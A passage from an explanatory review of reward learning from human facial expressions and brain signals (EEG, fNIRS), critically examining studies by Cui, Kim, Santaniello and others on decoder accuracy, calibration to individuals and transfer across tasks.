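The ranking A, B, C is the most likely, at 34%, though it is still more likely to be wrong than right. But A is the best object in both of the top two rows, which together have 59% of the belief, and where the bus should drive depends mainly on which object is best.

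During live learning, the agent follows a policy that is roughly optimal for the single most likely ranking, which ignores what it has learned about the other rankings. The most likely ranking makes C the worst object, but averaged over all six rankings, C is worth about −1.0 and B about −1.6, so a bus that had to hit B or C should choose C.

### The independence assumption

To derive the update, Cui and colleagues assume that P(x | m) = P(x), meaning that the overall mixture of reactions is the same whichever ranking is true. They justify this by noting that the observer sees the reward, but that only shows that the ranking affects a reaction through the reward the observer has just seen. The mixture can still depend on the ranking. For example, if the bus always drives to object A, the observer will often nod if A is a passenger and often frown if A is a parked car.

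The assumption holds when the bus reaches all three kinds of object equally often, because the observer then sees the same mixture of rewards under every ranking. The bus in the training videos roughly did this, but a learning agent heads for whichever kind it currently estimates to be best.

The agent doesn't need the assumption if it divides each of the decoder's probabilities by how common that reward was in the training data. The division makes no difference if the three rewards were equally common, but it can matter a lot otherwise. Suppose that passengers made up half of the training events and the other two kinds of event a quarter each, and that a useless decoder ignores the face and always outputs (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the bus happens to reach A six times and B and C once each, updating without the division raises the agent's belief that A is best from 33% to 94%, whereas with the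 division the belief stays at 33%. Without the division, the agent will then pursue A even more, which strengthens the belief further.

Multiplying the probabilities also treats each reaction as separate evidence. If the bus in the first example reaches all three objects again and the decoder gives the same outputs, the belief in A, B, C rises from 34% to 51%, and the belief that A is best from 59% to 79%. This is correct if the observer reacted anew each time. But if one long expression spans several windows, the agent counts it more than once and becomes too confident.

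### The live test

Cui and colleagues tested whether the update could improve driving in real time. They trained one decoder on all the Robotaxi recordings and used it with ten new observers, who each watched one episode. The agent never received the true reward, which the researchers used only to measure its performance.

The return was positive in nine of the ten sessions and significantly higher than a random policy's in eight. In seven sessions, the rewards that the agent considered most likely at the end lead to optimal behaviour. If these are the two rankings that put passengers first, an agent guessing at random would pick one of them a third of the time, and would have about a 2% chance of doing so in seven or more of ten sessions. In three sessions, the agent's belief settled firmly on those two rankings.

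This was a harder test than ranking rewards from held-out episodes, because the decoder had never been trained on these people. It was also less vulnerable to the self-reinforcing error described above. A decoder that ignored faces could make the agent keep pursuing one kind of object, but that object would be a roadblock or a parked car as often as a passenger, as long as the program did not favour passengers at the start.

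Because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented ordinary laboratory work, Cui and colleagues recruited friends and ran the sessions in their own homes. They did not pay the observers and skipped the practice drive, and they suspect that both changes made the results worse. Recruiting friends may have improved the results, since people may react more openly in front of friends than alone in a laboratory and may want a friend's experiment to succeed. Ten sessions without a comparison group can't separate these effects, and Cui and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

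### Starting from a wrong belief

Cui and colleagues tested whether human reactions could correct an agent's mistaken belief about what people want. They pooled the decoder's outputs from the held-out episodes, drew them in random order and updated the agent's belief from six different starting points, repeating the process 100 times. The agent eventually reached the true ranking from four of the six starting points.

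The hardest starting point was a 90% belief in the ranking that correctly put passengers first but swapped the two losses, roadblocks and parked cars. This was harder to correct than a strong belief in the exact reverse of the truth, because every reaction to a passenger is evidence against the reversed ranking but irrelevant to the swap. To correct the swap, the agent has to rely on the very small difference between a frown at a roadblock and a frown at a parked car.

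If an agent starts with 90% of its belief on one wrong ranking and the rest spread evenly over five others, including the true one, it treats the wrong ranking as 45 times as likely as the true one. If each informative event multiplied the odds of the true ranking against the wrong one by 1.5, the agent would need 10 such events before it considered the true ranking more likely. If the factor were 1.1, it would need 40.

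Cui and colleagues recommend starting from equal beliefs unless there is a good reason not to. They also note that the test used recordings of a bus whose policy was fixed, so a live agent may learn differently. The test was also easier because it pooled the reactions of 17 people. A household robot may have only one owner, whose face may be hard to read.

### Adding the reaction to the task's reward

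A belief over six rankings is practical to compute, but most tasks have far more possible reward functions. Many researchers therefore skip the inference and add the decoder's output to the task's existing reward. This helps most when the existing reward is sparse, meaning the agent receives almost no information until it succeeds or crashes.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error from two seconds of EEG, and the arm received

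r = 1 − p

multiplied by a weight, on top of a sparse reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Kim and colleagues compared this with the sparse reward alone and with an engineered reward that also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path.

In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG reward, 54% with the engineered reward and 0% with the sparse reward. The standard deviations for the EEG and engineered rewards were about 40 percentage points, so some runs did very well and others hardly learned. Kim and colleagues describe the EEG reward as comparable to the engineered one. They also argue that EEG can convey preferences that are hard to write down, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles.

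### What the people were reacting to

Kim and colleagues replayed existing EEG recordings of 12 people instead of recording anyone watching this arm. The recordings came from an experiment in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018), which used a small humanoid robot called NAO and involved no can or obstacle. In each trial, a square appeared to the left or right of the robot's head or above it. The participant pressed the matching arrow key, and the robot turned its head towards the square or, in about 35% of trials, somewhere else. The turn took 130 milliseconds.

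To use these recordings as feedback, a program must choose which one to play after each movement of the arm. Kim and colleagues state that they fed "time-aligned" recordings to the decoder as a simulated stream of feedback, but they do not give a rule for matching a recording to what the arm has just done. Suzie Kim's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, does not give one either.

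The program may have classified each movement as right or wrong itself, then played a matching EEG recording from either an error or a correct turn. In that case, the information about the arm came from the program's classification, and the EEG only added noise. The experiment would then show that an arm can learn from feedback with realistic decoding errors. This is useful to know, but the program could have sent its classification to the arm directly.

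Alternatively, the program may have played the recordings in order, whatever the arm was doing. The decoded reward would then contain no information about the arm's behaviour, and any benefit would have to be a side effect of adding random numbers to the reward. Shuffling the recordings would have distinguished the two possibilities, since it would remove the benefit only if the recordings had matched the movements.

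Under either possibility, the experiment can't show that people dislike it when an arm passes too close to a cereal box, or that their EEG reveals this. It also provides little evidence about whether a person could supply enough feedback. Training lasted 150,000 steps, and each participant in the original experiment provided about 500 trials with the robot. If every step used one recording, the program would have had to play each of a participant's recordings about 300 times. A live observer who needed two seconds per step would have to watch for about 83 hours.

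Other researchers have recorded EEG from people watching the robot itself. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026), a review of 13 studies, describes a robot arm that learned which action each human gesture called for, using error-related potentials as its reward. Detection was about 87% accurate. In a similar gesture experiment, reported in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), participants first watched a simulated robot that made a preprogrammed error 11% of the time. In experiments like these, the person reacts to the same action that the reaction is used to evaluate, though matching actions to a few gestures is much simpler than steering an arm around obstacles. All 13 studies in the 2026 review took place in laboratories.

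### How much weight to give the reaction

Kim and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the EEG reward and obtained the highest returns with 0.7. In a later experiment with the same recordings, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the reward to

r = 0.5 − p

so that an uncertain decoder adds nothing and a probable error counts as a loss. They trained a similar arm for 250,000 steps with weights from 0 to 0.5.

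| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The best weight was now 0.3, and 0.5 was worse than no EEG reward. The success rates had standard deviations between 0.32 and 0.45, so the order of the middle rows may well be due to chance. The arm collided more often with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than without EEG, although Kim and colleagues conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions.

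They attribute the failure at a weight of 0.5 to noise in the decoder, which a large weight amplifies, and suggest that this noise made the arm too cautious. The low number of collisions fits this explanation. But if the recordings did match the arm's movements, the formula may also be a cause, because it rewards the arm for being harmless. An arm that hovers above the table, with p at 0.1, receives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per step. At a weight of 0.5, a thousand such steps add up to 200, and the arm may get more reward by hovering than by risking a collision to reach the can. The earlier formula, 1 − p, rewards hovering even more.

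A designer can't reuse a good weight from one experiment in another, because the right value depends on the size of the task's own rewards, the length of an episode and the reliability of the decoder. An agent that needs human reactions because its reward is unknown also has no success rate to use for tuning the weight.

### Correcting the value of an action

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* compares several uses of the same decoder. Its recordings came from 21 people who watched or remotely controlled a simulated robot arm that had to move a black cube. Each recorded step contains the arm's state, its action, the reward and the brain signal from that moment, which avoids the problem of matching signals to actions. A new agent received these steps and otherwise learned by trial and error.

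They used the brain signal to change the reward of a step, its action value or its priority, which determines how often the agent learns from that step again. The formula was the same each time:

n = (x + c · μ[ŷ]) · β

Here x is the current value of the quantity, ŷ is the decoder's output, such as "optimal", and μ[ŷ] is the quantity's average over all steps of that kind. The decoder's confidence is c, and β is a scaling factor. Suppose an action value is 2, β is 1, and the average value is 5 for optimal actions and 1 for other actions. If the decoder outputs "optimal" with a confidence of 0.7, the value rises to 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5. If it outputs "not optimal" with the same confidence, the value rises to 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.7.

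Changing the action values helped most, alone or together with the other two changes. Changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the reward had almost no effect. Each result is an average of five runs. The comparison agent learned from the same recorded steps without the brain signals, so those steps alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers attribute this to action values influencing the policy most directly, but that can't be the whole reason. The agent trains its action values towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), so adding 3 to the reward has the same effect as adding 3 to the target. The size of the correction probably matters more. In a task where most steps have the same reward, optimal and bad steps have nearly the same average reward, so μ hardly depends on the decoder's output. Their average action values differ more. The decoder also learned from labels of whether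 an action was optimal, which depends on the action's long-term value rather than its immediate reward.

To check that the brain signals were responsible for the advantage, the researchers randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs, a kind of control that the EEG reward experiments needed. As they flipped more, agents with changed action values lost more of their advantage over the comparison agent. Agents with changed rewards, which had no advantage to lose, were unaffected.

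Some of the improvement may come from changing the action values at all, whatever the brain signal was. Flipping half the outputs of a two-class decoder removes all their information. Yet agents using these outputs still did about as well as agents with a three-class decoder, at least when the recordings came from people who were watching. With those recordings, the three-class agents beat the comparison agent in most conditions.

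The recordings helped most when the agent received them at the start of training, somewhat if it had already reached a success rate of 0.2, and not at all after that. This would be expected if noisy feedback mainly reduces aimless exploration, since an agent that already succeeds regularly has better information of its own.

The researchers trained each decoder on all the available participants. If the training data included the recordings they later used to guide the agent, the decoder would have been more accurate on those recordings than on a new person's. They also acknowledge that they do not know whether the participants agreed with the labels, which came from a near-optimal policy.

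### How accurate a decoder must be

All of these methods rely on the agent receiving a lot of feedback, so that individual mistakes average out. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies actions as good or bad with probability a, and its mistakes are independent. If the agent receives 25 pieces of feedback on the same action and takes the majority verdict, it will be right about 98% of the time when a is 0.70, 85% when a is 0.60 and 69% when a is 0.55. The amount of feedback it needs for a given level of certainty grows roughly in proportion to

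1 / (2a − 1)²

This is about 6 for an accuracy of 0.70, 25 for 0.60 and 100 for 0.55. A drop from 0.70 to 0.55 therefore multiplies the observer's work by 16.

A live experiment fits this pattern. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, had seven people watch a simulated wheeled robot find its way around obstacles. The robot moved every 1.5 seconds, so a 25-minute session could yield about 1,000 judgements. Feedback from the five people whose decoders had accuracies between 0.60 and 0.67 helped the robot learn, while feedback from the other two, at 0.56 and 0.57, did not. Accuracies of 0.60 and above were also sufficient in simulations with artificial feedback.

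Such low accuracy was enough partly because Akinola and colleagues did not add the feedback to the reward. The robot first learned a rough policy from the decoded judgements, then used it to guide exploration while learning from a sparse reward of +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. At first it followed the rough policy in 80% of episodes, and this share fell to zero halfway through training. A wrong judgement could slow the robot's learning but could not change its objective. Like the safeguard in DQN-TAMER, this approach depends on the task having its own reward.

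An agent can also make better use of a poor decoder by choosing when to listen. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, worked with decoders whose accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Their agent keeps a running amount of evidence that each action is good, e_g, or bad, e_b, and calculates its confidence as

c = (e_g + e_b) / (e_g + e_b + 2)

With 3 units of evidence for an action and 1 against, the confidence is 4/6, or 0.67. With 30 for and 10 against, it is 40/42, or 0.95, although the balance of evidence is the same. The agent slows down for the observer only when its confidence is low. It also keeps a separate store of feedback that agrees with its confident predictions and learns from it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that a robot arm learned to reach around an obstacle faster and with less feedback than with earlier methods. However,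 if the agent becomes confident of something false, it will store the feedback that supports its mistake and leave out the feedback that could correct it.

Averaging feedback cancels out only a decoder's random mistakes. If a decoder responds to surprise instead of errors, more feedback will reinforce the agent's wrong conclusion. Two decoders with an accuracy of 0.65 can therefore perform very differently in practice if one errs at random and the other always errs about the same actions.

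The required accuracy also depends on whether the agent acts on each output separately. Suppose 5% of a robot's actions are errors, and the decoder is right 70% of the time about both errors and correct actions. It will correctly flag 3.5% of all actions and wrongly flag 28.5%, so only about one flag in nine marks an error. Stopping at every flag would therefore be impractical, but the robot could still learn by averaging the flags over many repetitions, because the decoder flags 70% of errors and only 30% of correct actions.

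## Differences between people and calibration to one person

A decoder with an average accuracy of 70% may be right 85% of the time about one person and 55% of the time about another. The feedback a robot needs to reach a given certainty is proportional to 1 / (2a − 1)², where a is the decoder's accuracy, so the robot would need about 49 times as much from the second person.

People differ in how much they react, in which reactions they show to the same event, and in how strongly they care about the outcome. A simple model separates these differences:

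x = b + g · w · r · d + noise

Here x is a list of measurements, such as the positions of the brows, lips and head, and b is the same list for the person at rest. r is the reward, w is how much the person cares about it, and g is how expressive they are. The list d describes the form of their reaction: which measurements change with reward, in which direction, and by how much relative to each other. The model ignores timing and expectations.

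### Differences that rescaling can remove

In an invented example, Ana's brows lower by 1 unit after good events and 3 after bad ones, while Ben's lower by 0.2 and 0.6. A decoder that has learned from Ana that anything above 2 means a bad event will never detect one from Ben. Subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation fixes this. If good and bad events are equally common, the averages are 2 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. Good events then score −1 and bad events +1 for both people.

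This normalisation needs no labels, but it relies on the person having seen a mixture of events. If Ben's robot only fails, his average is 0.6, and the decoder will treat his frown as his neutral face. *Action Units Recognition Using Improved Pairwise Deep Architecture* (2021) describes two corrections that Baltrušaitis and colleagues developed for facial action units. One subtracts each person's median, which assumes that many of the images are neutral. The other subtracts a low percentile of the person's estimated intensities, so it should work even if the person is only occasionally neutral. Both correct only the resting level b, so Ben's reaction is still a fifth as strong as Ana's.

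EEG researchers often subtract a separate baseline for each event. Bhattacharyya, Konar and colleagues (2017), in *A Generic Transferable EEG Decoder for Online Detection of Error Potential*, used recordings of people spelling words with a program that read each letter from their EEG. They averaged the voltage over the 200 milliseconds before the program displayed its chosen letter and subtracted this average from the voltage during the following second. If the voltage has drifted to 4 microvolts before the letter appears and then peaks at 9, the peak counts as 5. Subtracting the baseline removes slow drift but does not make a weak response stronger.

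Euclidean alignment goes further. According to *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?* (2026), it reduces the differences between people by "whitening" each person's covariance. The covariance matrix C records how much the signal at each electrode varies and how the electrodes vary together. The program averages C over all of a person's trials and then transforms each trial X:

X′ = C^(−1/2) X

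On average, every person's transformed signals then have the same variance at each electrode and no correlation between electrodes. This too requires no labels.

None of these methods can correct a difference in the form of the reaction, d. If Cleo presses her lips together after a mistake and never moves her brows, rescaling her brow measurements does not help. The decoder needs labelled examples of Cleo watching good and bad events. Outside the laboratory, reactions may take many forms. When a robot made repeated errors in *Signal or 'Noise'*, people disengaged in 46% of interactions, for example by looking at their phones or walking away, and physically stepped in to help in 69%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some interactions included both. A few labelled examples may therefore not cover all the ways that even one person reacts.

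Differences in how much people care are harder to deal with. The recordings depend only on the product g · w, so a calm person who cares a lot and an expressive person who cares a little can produce the same recordings. This doesn't matter if the robot only has to rank events for one person. But if w is close to zero, the recording is almost all noise, and rescaling amplifies that noise. If w is negative, as for the observer who grins at crashes, labels taken from the task's reward are wrong. The designer has to give people a stake in the outcome or ask them what they want.

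### Observers who are hard to read

In EMPATHIC, most of the observers whom the six authors had found hard to read were also hard for the decoder. Calibrating on an observer's own labelled data would help if their reactions were unusual, but not if their face hardly moved. The agreement between the authors and the decoder suggests that these observers' faces hardly moved, but both worked from the same single episode per observer, so some people may have been difficult only in that episode. Cui and colleagues expected personal decoders to work better but did not train any, so this remains untested on their data.

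### fNIRS decoders on new people

Santaniello and colleagues tested both personal and shared decoders. They recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 (14 women and 11 men) and excluded two from the analysis. The fNIRS device was a headband over the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead.

The experiment used three simulated tasks: moving a block to a marked spot with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between two flags (Lunar Lander), and flying a bird through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). People either watched a program perform a task or performed it themselves, which made six conditions. Each person completed three or four conditions of two to five minutes each, and every condition had at least ten people.

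While people watched, the program started well and later began to fail. For instance, the robot arm either moved smoothly to the wrong place, which Santaniello and colleagues labelled "suboptimal", or jerked about and sometimes dropped or threw the block, which they labelled "worst-case". Two-class decoders separated optimal from suboptimal behaviour, and three-class decoders also had to recognise worst-case behaviour.

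Decoders trained and tested on the same person reached an F1 score of 0.79 with two classes and 0.75 with three. None could predict performance from another person's recordings.

Santaniello and colleagues then trained decoders on data from many people together. They tested these pooled decoders on withheld data from the same people, on new people, and on new people after calibration. To calibrate a decoder, they continued its training with 20% of the new person's data and tested it on the rest. Chance was 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three.

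| Condition | Same people, 2 classes | New people, 2 classes | Calibrated, 2 classes | Same people, 3 classes | New people, 3 classes | Calibrated, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
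| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

On new people, the pooled decoders did about as well as guessing or worse. If a decoder puts all of a person's recordings in one of two equally common classes, its F1 score averaged over the classes falls to 0.33, so a tendency to do this could explain the scores below chance. Differences in resting level are unlikely to be the only cause, because the researchers calibrated the signal using a 20-second rest at the start of each recording.

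Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised the scores by a relative 17% with two classes and 41% with three. In their table, the average two-class score rises from 0.49 to 0.55, which is closer to 13%, and the average three-class score rises from 0.29 to 0.41. Even after calibration, the two-class scores are only 0.52 to 0.57. A decoder this close to chance would need a very large amount of feedback to teach a robot anything.

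Even these modest gains may be overstated, because the windows of data overlapped. If the researchers assigned windows to training and testing at random, many test windows shared most of their content with a training window, and a decoder could do well by recognising a particular stretch of the recording. This would inflate the scores for personal, pooled and calibrated decoders, but not for uncalibrated decoders tested on new people.

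The study also lacks a decoder trained only on the new person's 20%, so we can't tell whether the other people's data helped. That 20% is at most one minute of a five-minute recording, so a longer calibration might work much better.

The researchers also trained decoders to estimate how far each action was from what ten near-optimal policies would have done. For familiar people, these decoders accounted for an average of 77% of the variation when people were watching and 81% when they were in control. The decoders did not generalise to new people. The best result after calibration with 30% of the person's data was for people controlling Lunar Lander, where the variation accounted for rose from 1% to 23%.

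Some participants described watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird as "boring". Santaniello and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the slightly lower performance in the watching conditions. In the model above, these participants had a low w, and neither rescaling nor labels can increase how much a person cares about the game.

### EEG decoders without calibration

Error-related potentials carry over to new people much better. Researchers still usually calibrate a decoder for each person, which takes 20 to 30 minutes and can be tedious. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to eliminate this step by training a decoder on 15 simulated people.

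The simulation placed sources of brain activity in a model of the head, and these sources produced the typical peaks of the response to errors. It varied the timing, width and height of each peak by up to 20% from trial to trial, moved the sources by up to 10 millimetres from person to person, and added noise. Each simulated person produced 1,200 responses, 20% of them to errors.

They then tested the decoder on people playing a game of Snake in which the snake sometimes turned the wrong way. Seven people used a keyboard, once wearing dry electrodes and once wearing wet ones, and 13 others controlled the snake with imagined movements. The researchers compared training on the simulated data with training on the person's own data and training on data from everyone except that person (leave-one-person-out). The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on errors and the accuracy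 on correct events, so chance is 50%.

| Test data | Trained on the same person | Trained on the other people | Trained on simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new simulated people | 82.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| Keyboard, dry electrodes | 78.8% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Keyboard, wet electrodes | 82.3% | 72.6% | 71.0% |
| Imagined movements | not trained | 77.9% | 70.8% |

Simulated people were a good substitute for real ones in training a decoder to detect errors, as the two shared decoders did not differ significantly on this. The decoder trained on simulations was worse at recognising correct events, perhaps because few papers describe the brain's response to them, which left the researchers less to base the simulation on. With only seven people in the keyboard experiment, moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. However, the leave-one-person-out decoder had the advantage of learning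 from people who played the same game with the same equipment.

A personal decoder is not always the best choice. Lopes-Dias and colleagues, as reviewed by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, found no significant difference between personal and shared decoders in 15 people. The shared decoder did worse for some people whose personal decoders were above average, but better for those whose personal decoders were below average. If someone's own recordings are weak or noisy, clearer examples from other people may be more useful.

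Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a decoder on 16 people and tested it on 10 others. Its accuracy averaged 74% but ranged from 42% to 89% across individuals. The average is only three percentage points higher than a decoder would get by always outputting "correct", because the speller chose the correct letter 71% of the time.

Accuracy also exaggerates the differences between these people. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct event. It is 0.5 for guessing and does not depend on the cut-off, the score above which the decoder labels an event an error. One participant had an accuracy of 61% and an AUC of 0.76, while another had 82% and 0.73. The decoder's fixed cut-off may have suited only one of them, or the speller may have made fewer mistakes for one of them. A designer who knows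 roughly how often errors occur can easily correct a badly placed cut-off without labels, for example by flagging the 20% of events with the highest scores if the error rate is 20%.

More recent decoders have not eliminated the differences between people. *ERP-XTTN* (Wyman and Hirshfield, 2026) compared five methods using only three electrodes and no calibration data from the person being tested. On two datasets of EEG responses to a machine's errors, the methods' average AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 (11 people) and from 0.73 to 0.79 (6 people). The standard deviation between people was about 0.1 in both datasets, so AUC varied more between people than between methods.

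### Adding some of the person's own data

Fine-tuning combines a shared decoder with a small amount of personal data. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes the usual procedure:

1. Train a network on labelled recordings from many people.
2. Collect a few labelled recordings from the new person.
3. Continue training the network on these recordings, starting from the weights it already has.

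In one variant, everyone shares most of the network, and each person has their own final layers. This leaves far fewer weights to learn from each person's small sample.

A simpler method updates the average response to each kind of event. Suppose that the average brow movement after a bad event is 2 in the pool and 0.5 in the new person. The decoder can use the weighted average

m = (n × 0.5 + k × 2) / (n + k)

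where n is the number of labelled bad events from the new person, and k sets how much the designer trusts the pool. If k is 10, m is 1.5 after 5 events and 0.75 after 50. The decoder relies on other people at first and on the new person later.

Labelled data from a new person makes a large difference when adapting a shared decoder to them. In a study of 12 people by Schönleitner and colleagues, personal EEG decoders had a balanced accuracy of 88.3% and a shared decoder 72.7%. Adapting the shared decoder with labelled data from the new person raised its accuracy to 84.3%, while adapting it without labels lowered it to 68.5%. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also review this study.

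The unlabelled method was self-training, in which the decoder classifies the new person's recordings and then learns from its own answers. If it mistakes someone's response to a correct event for a response to an error, the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Self-training tended to help when the shared decoder was already more accurate than average for that person, so it was least useful for the people with the lowest accuracy.

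Calibration may also wear off. *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?* notes that earlier research has shown that EEG signals change between sessions and that same-day calibration helps. But this research has not separately tested whether one person's settings are still useful on a later day. If they aren't, the owner of a household robot would have to recalibrate regularly.

### Personalised facial decoders

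Research on robot errors still offers little help with personalising facial decoders. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success across different interactions with the same person, but does not test on new people. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) developed a decoder that uses a neck-worn camera, and it also generalises best within one person.

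Medical applications have gone further by adapting a decoder to a patient using only a short video of their neutral face. Doctors want to recognise pain in patients who have never been recorded in pain, and a neutral video is much easier to obtain. Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data*, used recordings of people exposed to painful heat. They trained a decoder on 77 people to distinguish strong pain from no pain, then adapted it to each of 10 others using only a neutral video.

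Without adaptation, average accuracy was 68.6%. Two standard methods for adapting without labels reduced it to 50.4% and 60.3%. A network that keeps training only on neutral faces becomes more likely to classify any face as neutral.

Sharafi and colleagues avoid this by generating the missing expressions. Their network separates the features that identify a person from those that make up an expression. It then combines the new person's identity with expressions from the training data to produce images of how that person might look in pain. They use these images to adapt the decoder. Accuracy rose to 80.2%, and most of the gain came from people whom the original decoder had classified poorly. Accuracy for one of them rose from 48% to 72%, while the three people who had started above 85% gained less than 5 points each.

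The method still had trouble with subtle expressions, particularly those of older people. It also uses expressions taken from other people, so it can't detect that somebody reacts in an unusual way. When the researchers fine-tuned the decoder with labelled images of each person both in pain and at rest, accuracy was 95.2%, 15 points higher than the method's. This suggests that accuracy can depend heavily on having labels, even for a reaction as strong as pain.

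A cheaper method resembles rescaling. Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition*, train a small "translator" network that changes the features extracted from one person's face to look like those from another's. For each feature, the translator tries to match the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the other person's face:

L = Σ (‖μ(f′) − μ(f*)‖² + ‖σ(f′) − σ(f*)‖²)

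Here f′ denotes the translated features, f* denotes the other person's features, and the sum covers several layers of the network. A separate term penalises the translator if translation changes the expression classifier's answer. For a new person, the researchers adjust the translator using a few neutral frames and leave the classifier unchanged. They report results comparable to or better than existing methods on four sets of videos, with less computation. But since the adjustment is designed to preserve the classifier's original answers, it cannot detect when those answers are wrong for this person.

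Designers can also choose whom the decoder learns from. The method in *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) starts with the people in the training data who are most relevant to the new person and gradually adds others. It improved performance for all 15 people tested on two sets of pain recordings. This could help when people's reactions differ in form, as long as someone in the training data reacts similarly to the new person.

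### Where the labels come from

Santaniello and colleagues calibrated their decoders with labels from the same task they tested them on. Such labels don't exist for a new task whose reward is unknown.

One solution is a short calibration task with a known reward. Before using a household robot, a new owner could watch ten minutes of Robotaxi while the game's software labels every pickup and crash. The decoder's accuracy would then no longer depend on the owner reacting like other people, but it would still depend on the owner reacting to the robot as they do to the game.

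EEG researchers already do something similar. In their earlier review, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe calibration sessions in which the machine deliberately errs at a controlled rate, usually 20% to 30%. In simulations based on recordings of eight people watching a cursor, calibration took an average of 202 trials per person and gave about 68% accuracy. At three seconds per trial, that is about ten minutes. Facial reactions would probably take longer to collect, because they are slower than EEG responses and many events produce no facial reaction.

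A calibration game can measure a person's resting face, their expressiveness and the form of their reactions, but not how much they care about the new task. Payment can make people care about the game, but the same people may be indifferent to whether a robot sorts cans correctly. Their reactions to the robot would then be weaker than their reactions in the game, and the decoder might score a serious mistake as a minor one.

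Labels can also come from the new task itself. The owner could press a button for the first few mistakes, as in the face valuing experiment, or the robot could make some obvious mistakes on purpose. Under some conditions, a program can learn a person's signals without any labels. Buttons and calibration games take some effort, but they are worthwhile if a few minutes of work make months of reactions usable.

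### People missing from the training data

A shared decoder works best for people who resemble those it learned from. The Robotaxi observers and the fNIRS participants were all under 30, so their data can't show whether a decoder works for a 75-year-old, who may be a more likely user of a household robot. The difficulties with older faces in the pain recordings are concerning, but that evidence comes from only a few people.

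Differences in health may matter even more. *Enabling Rapid Calibration of BCI Systems that Detect Movement-Related Cortical Potentials* (2026), which concerns children with cerebral palsy, cites earlier work on detecting intended movement from the EEG of people with the condition. Accuracy was about 75% with calibration on the same day, about 60% with a decoder from another session, and 40% to 53% with one trained on other people. These decoders detect intended movements, not reactions to a machine, but a reaction decoder could easily have the same problem. Someone with facial paralysis, for example, may care a great deal about what a robot does without showing it on their face.

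Excluding difficult participants can also make a decoder look better than it is. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues excluded one participant in the keyboard experiment who had slept badly and was extremely tired and unfocused. This is reasonable when testing how well a method can work, but people who own a household robot will often be tired and unfocused when they use it.

The robot can't easily detect poor decoding, because it has no true reward to compare with the decoder's output. If it learns from a whole household, the person whose reactions are easiest to decode may determine its behaviour. Suppose two people want opposite things, and the decoder is right 80% of the time about one and 55% about the other. If the robot averages their decoded approval, the first person's preference will have six times the influence, since 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1.

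Cui and colleagues suggest that personalized training may protect underserved groups from bias in the shared data. They also warn against treating a decoder's output as a description of someone's character. A person whose face the decoder can't interpret is not necessarily unemotional or indifferent. A calibration game with a known reward would at least reveal that the decoder can't interpret someone's reactions before the robot starts learning from them. If the decoder does no better than chance on a person's reactions, the robot should ask them for explicit feedback instead.

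## The assumption that lets a decoder move to a new task

A calibration game can show how one owner's face responds to gains and losses in the game. The robot then has to interpret the same face while it sorts cans. This works only if the owner's reactions mean the same thing in both places, which is the fourth premise of the argument for transfer. Its exact form is

P(x | r, s, a, task) = P(x | r)

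where x is the reaction, r the reward, s the situation and a the agent's action. Once the reward is given, it makes no difference to the reaction what the task was or what the agent did. Statisticians call this conditional independence. People may still frown more in one task than in another, as long as they do so only because the robot fails more often there.

The equation is never exactly true, if only because people's expectations also affect their reactions. Departures from it matter only if they are large enough to change which behaviour the robot learns.

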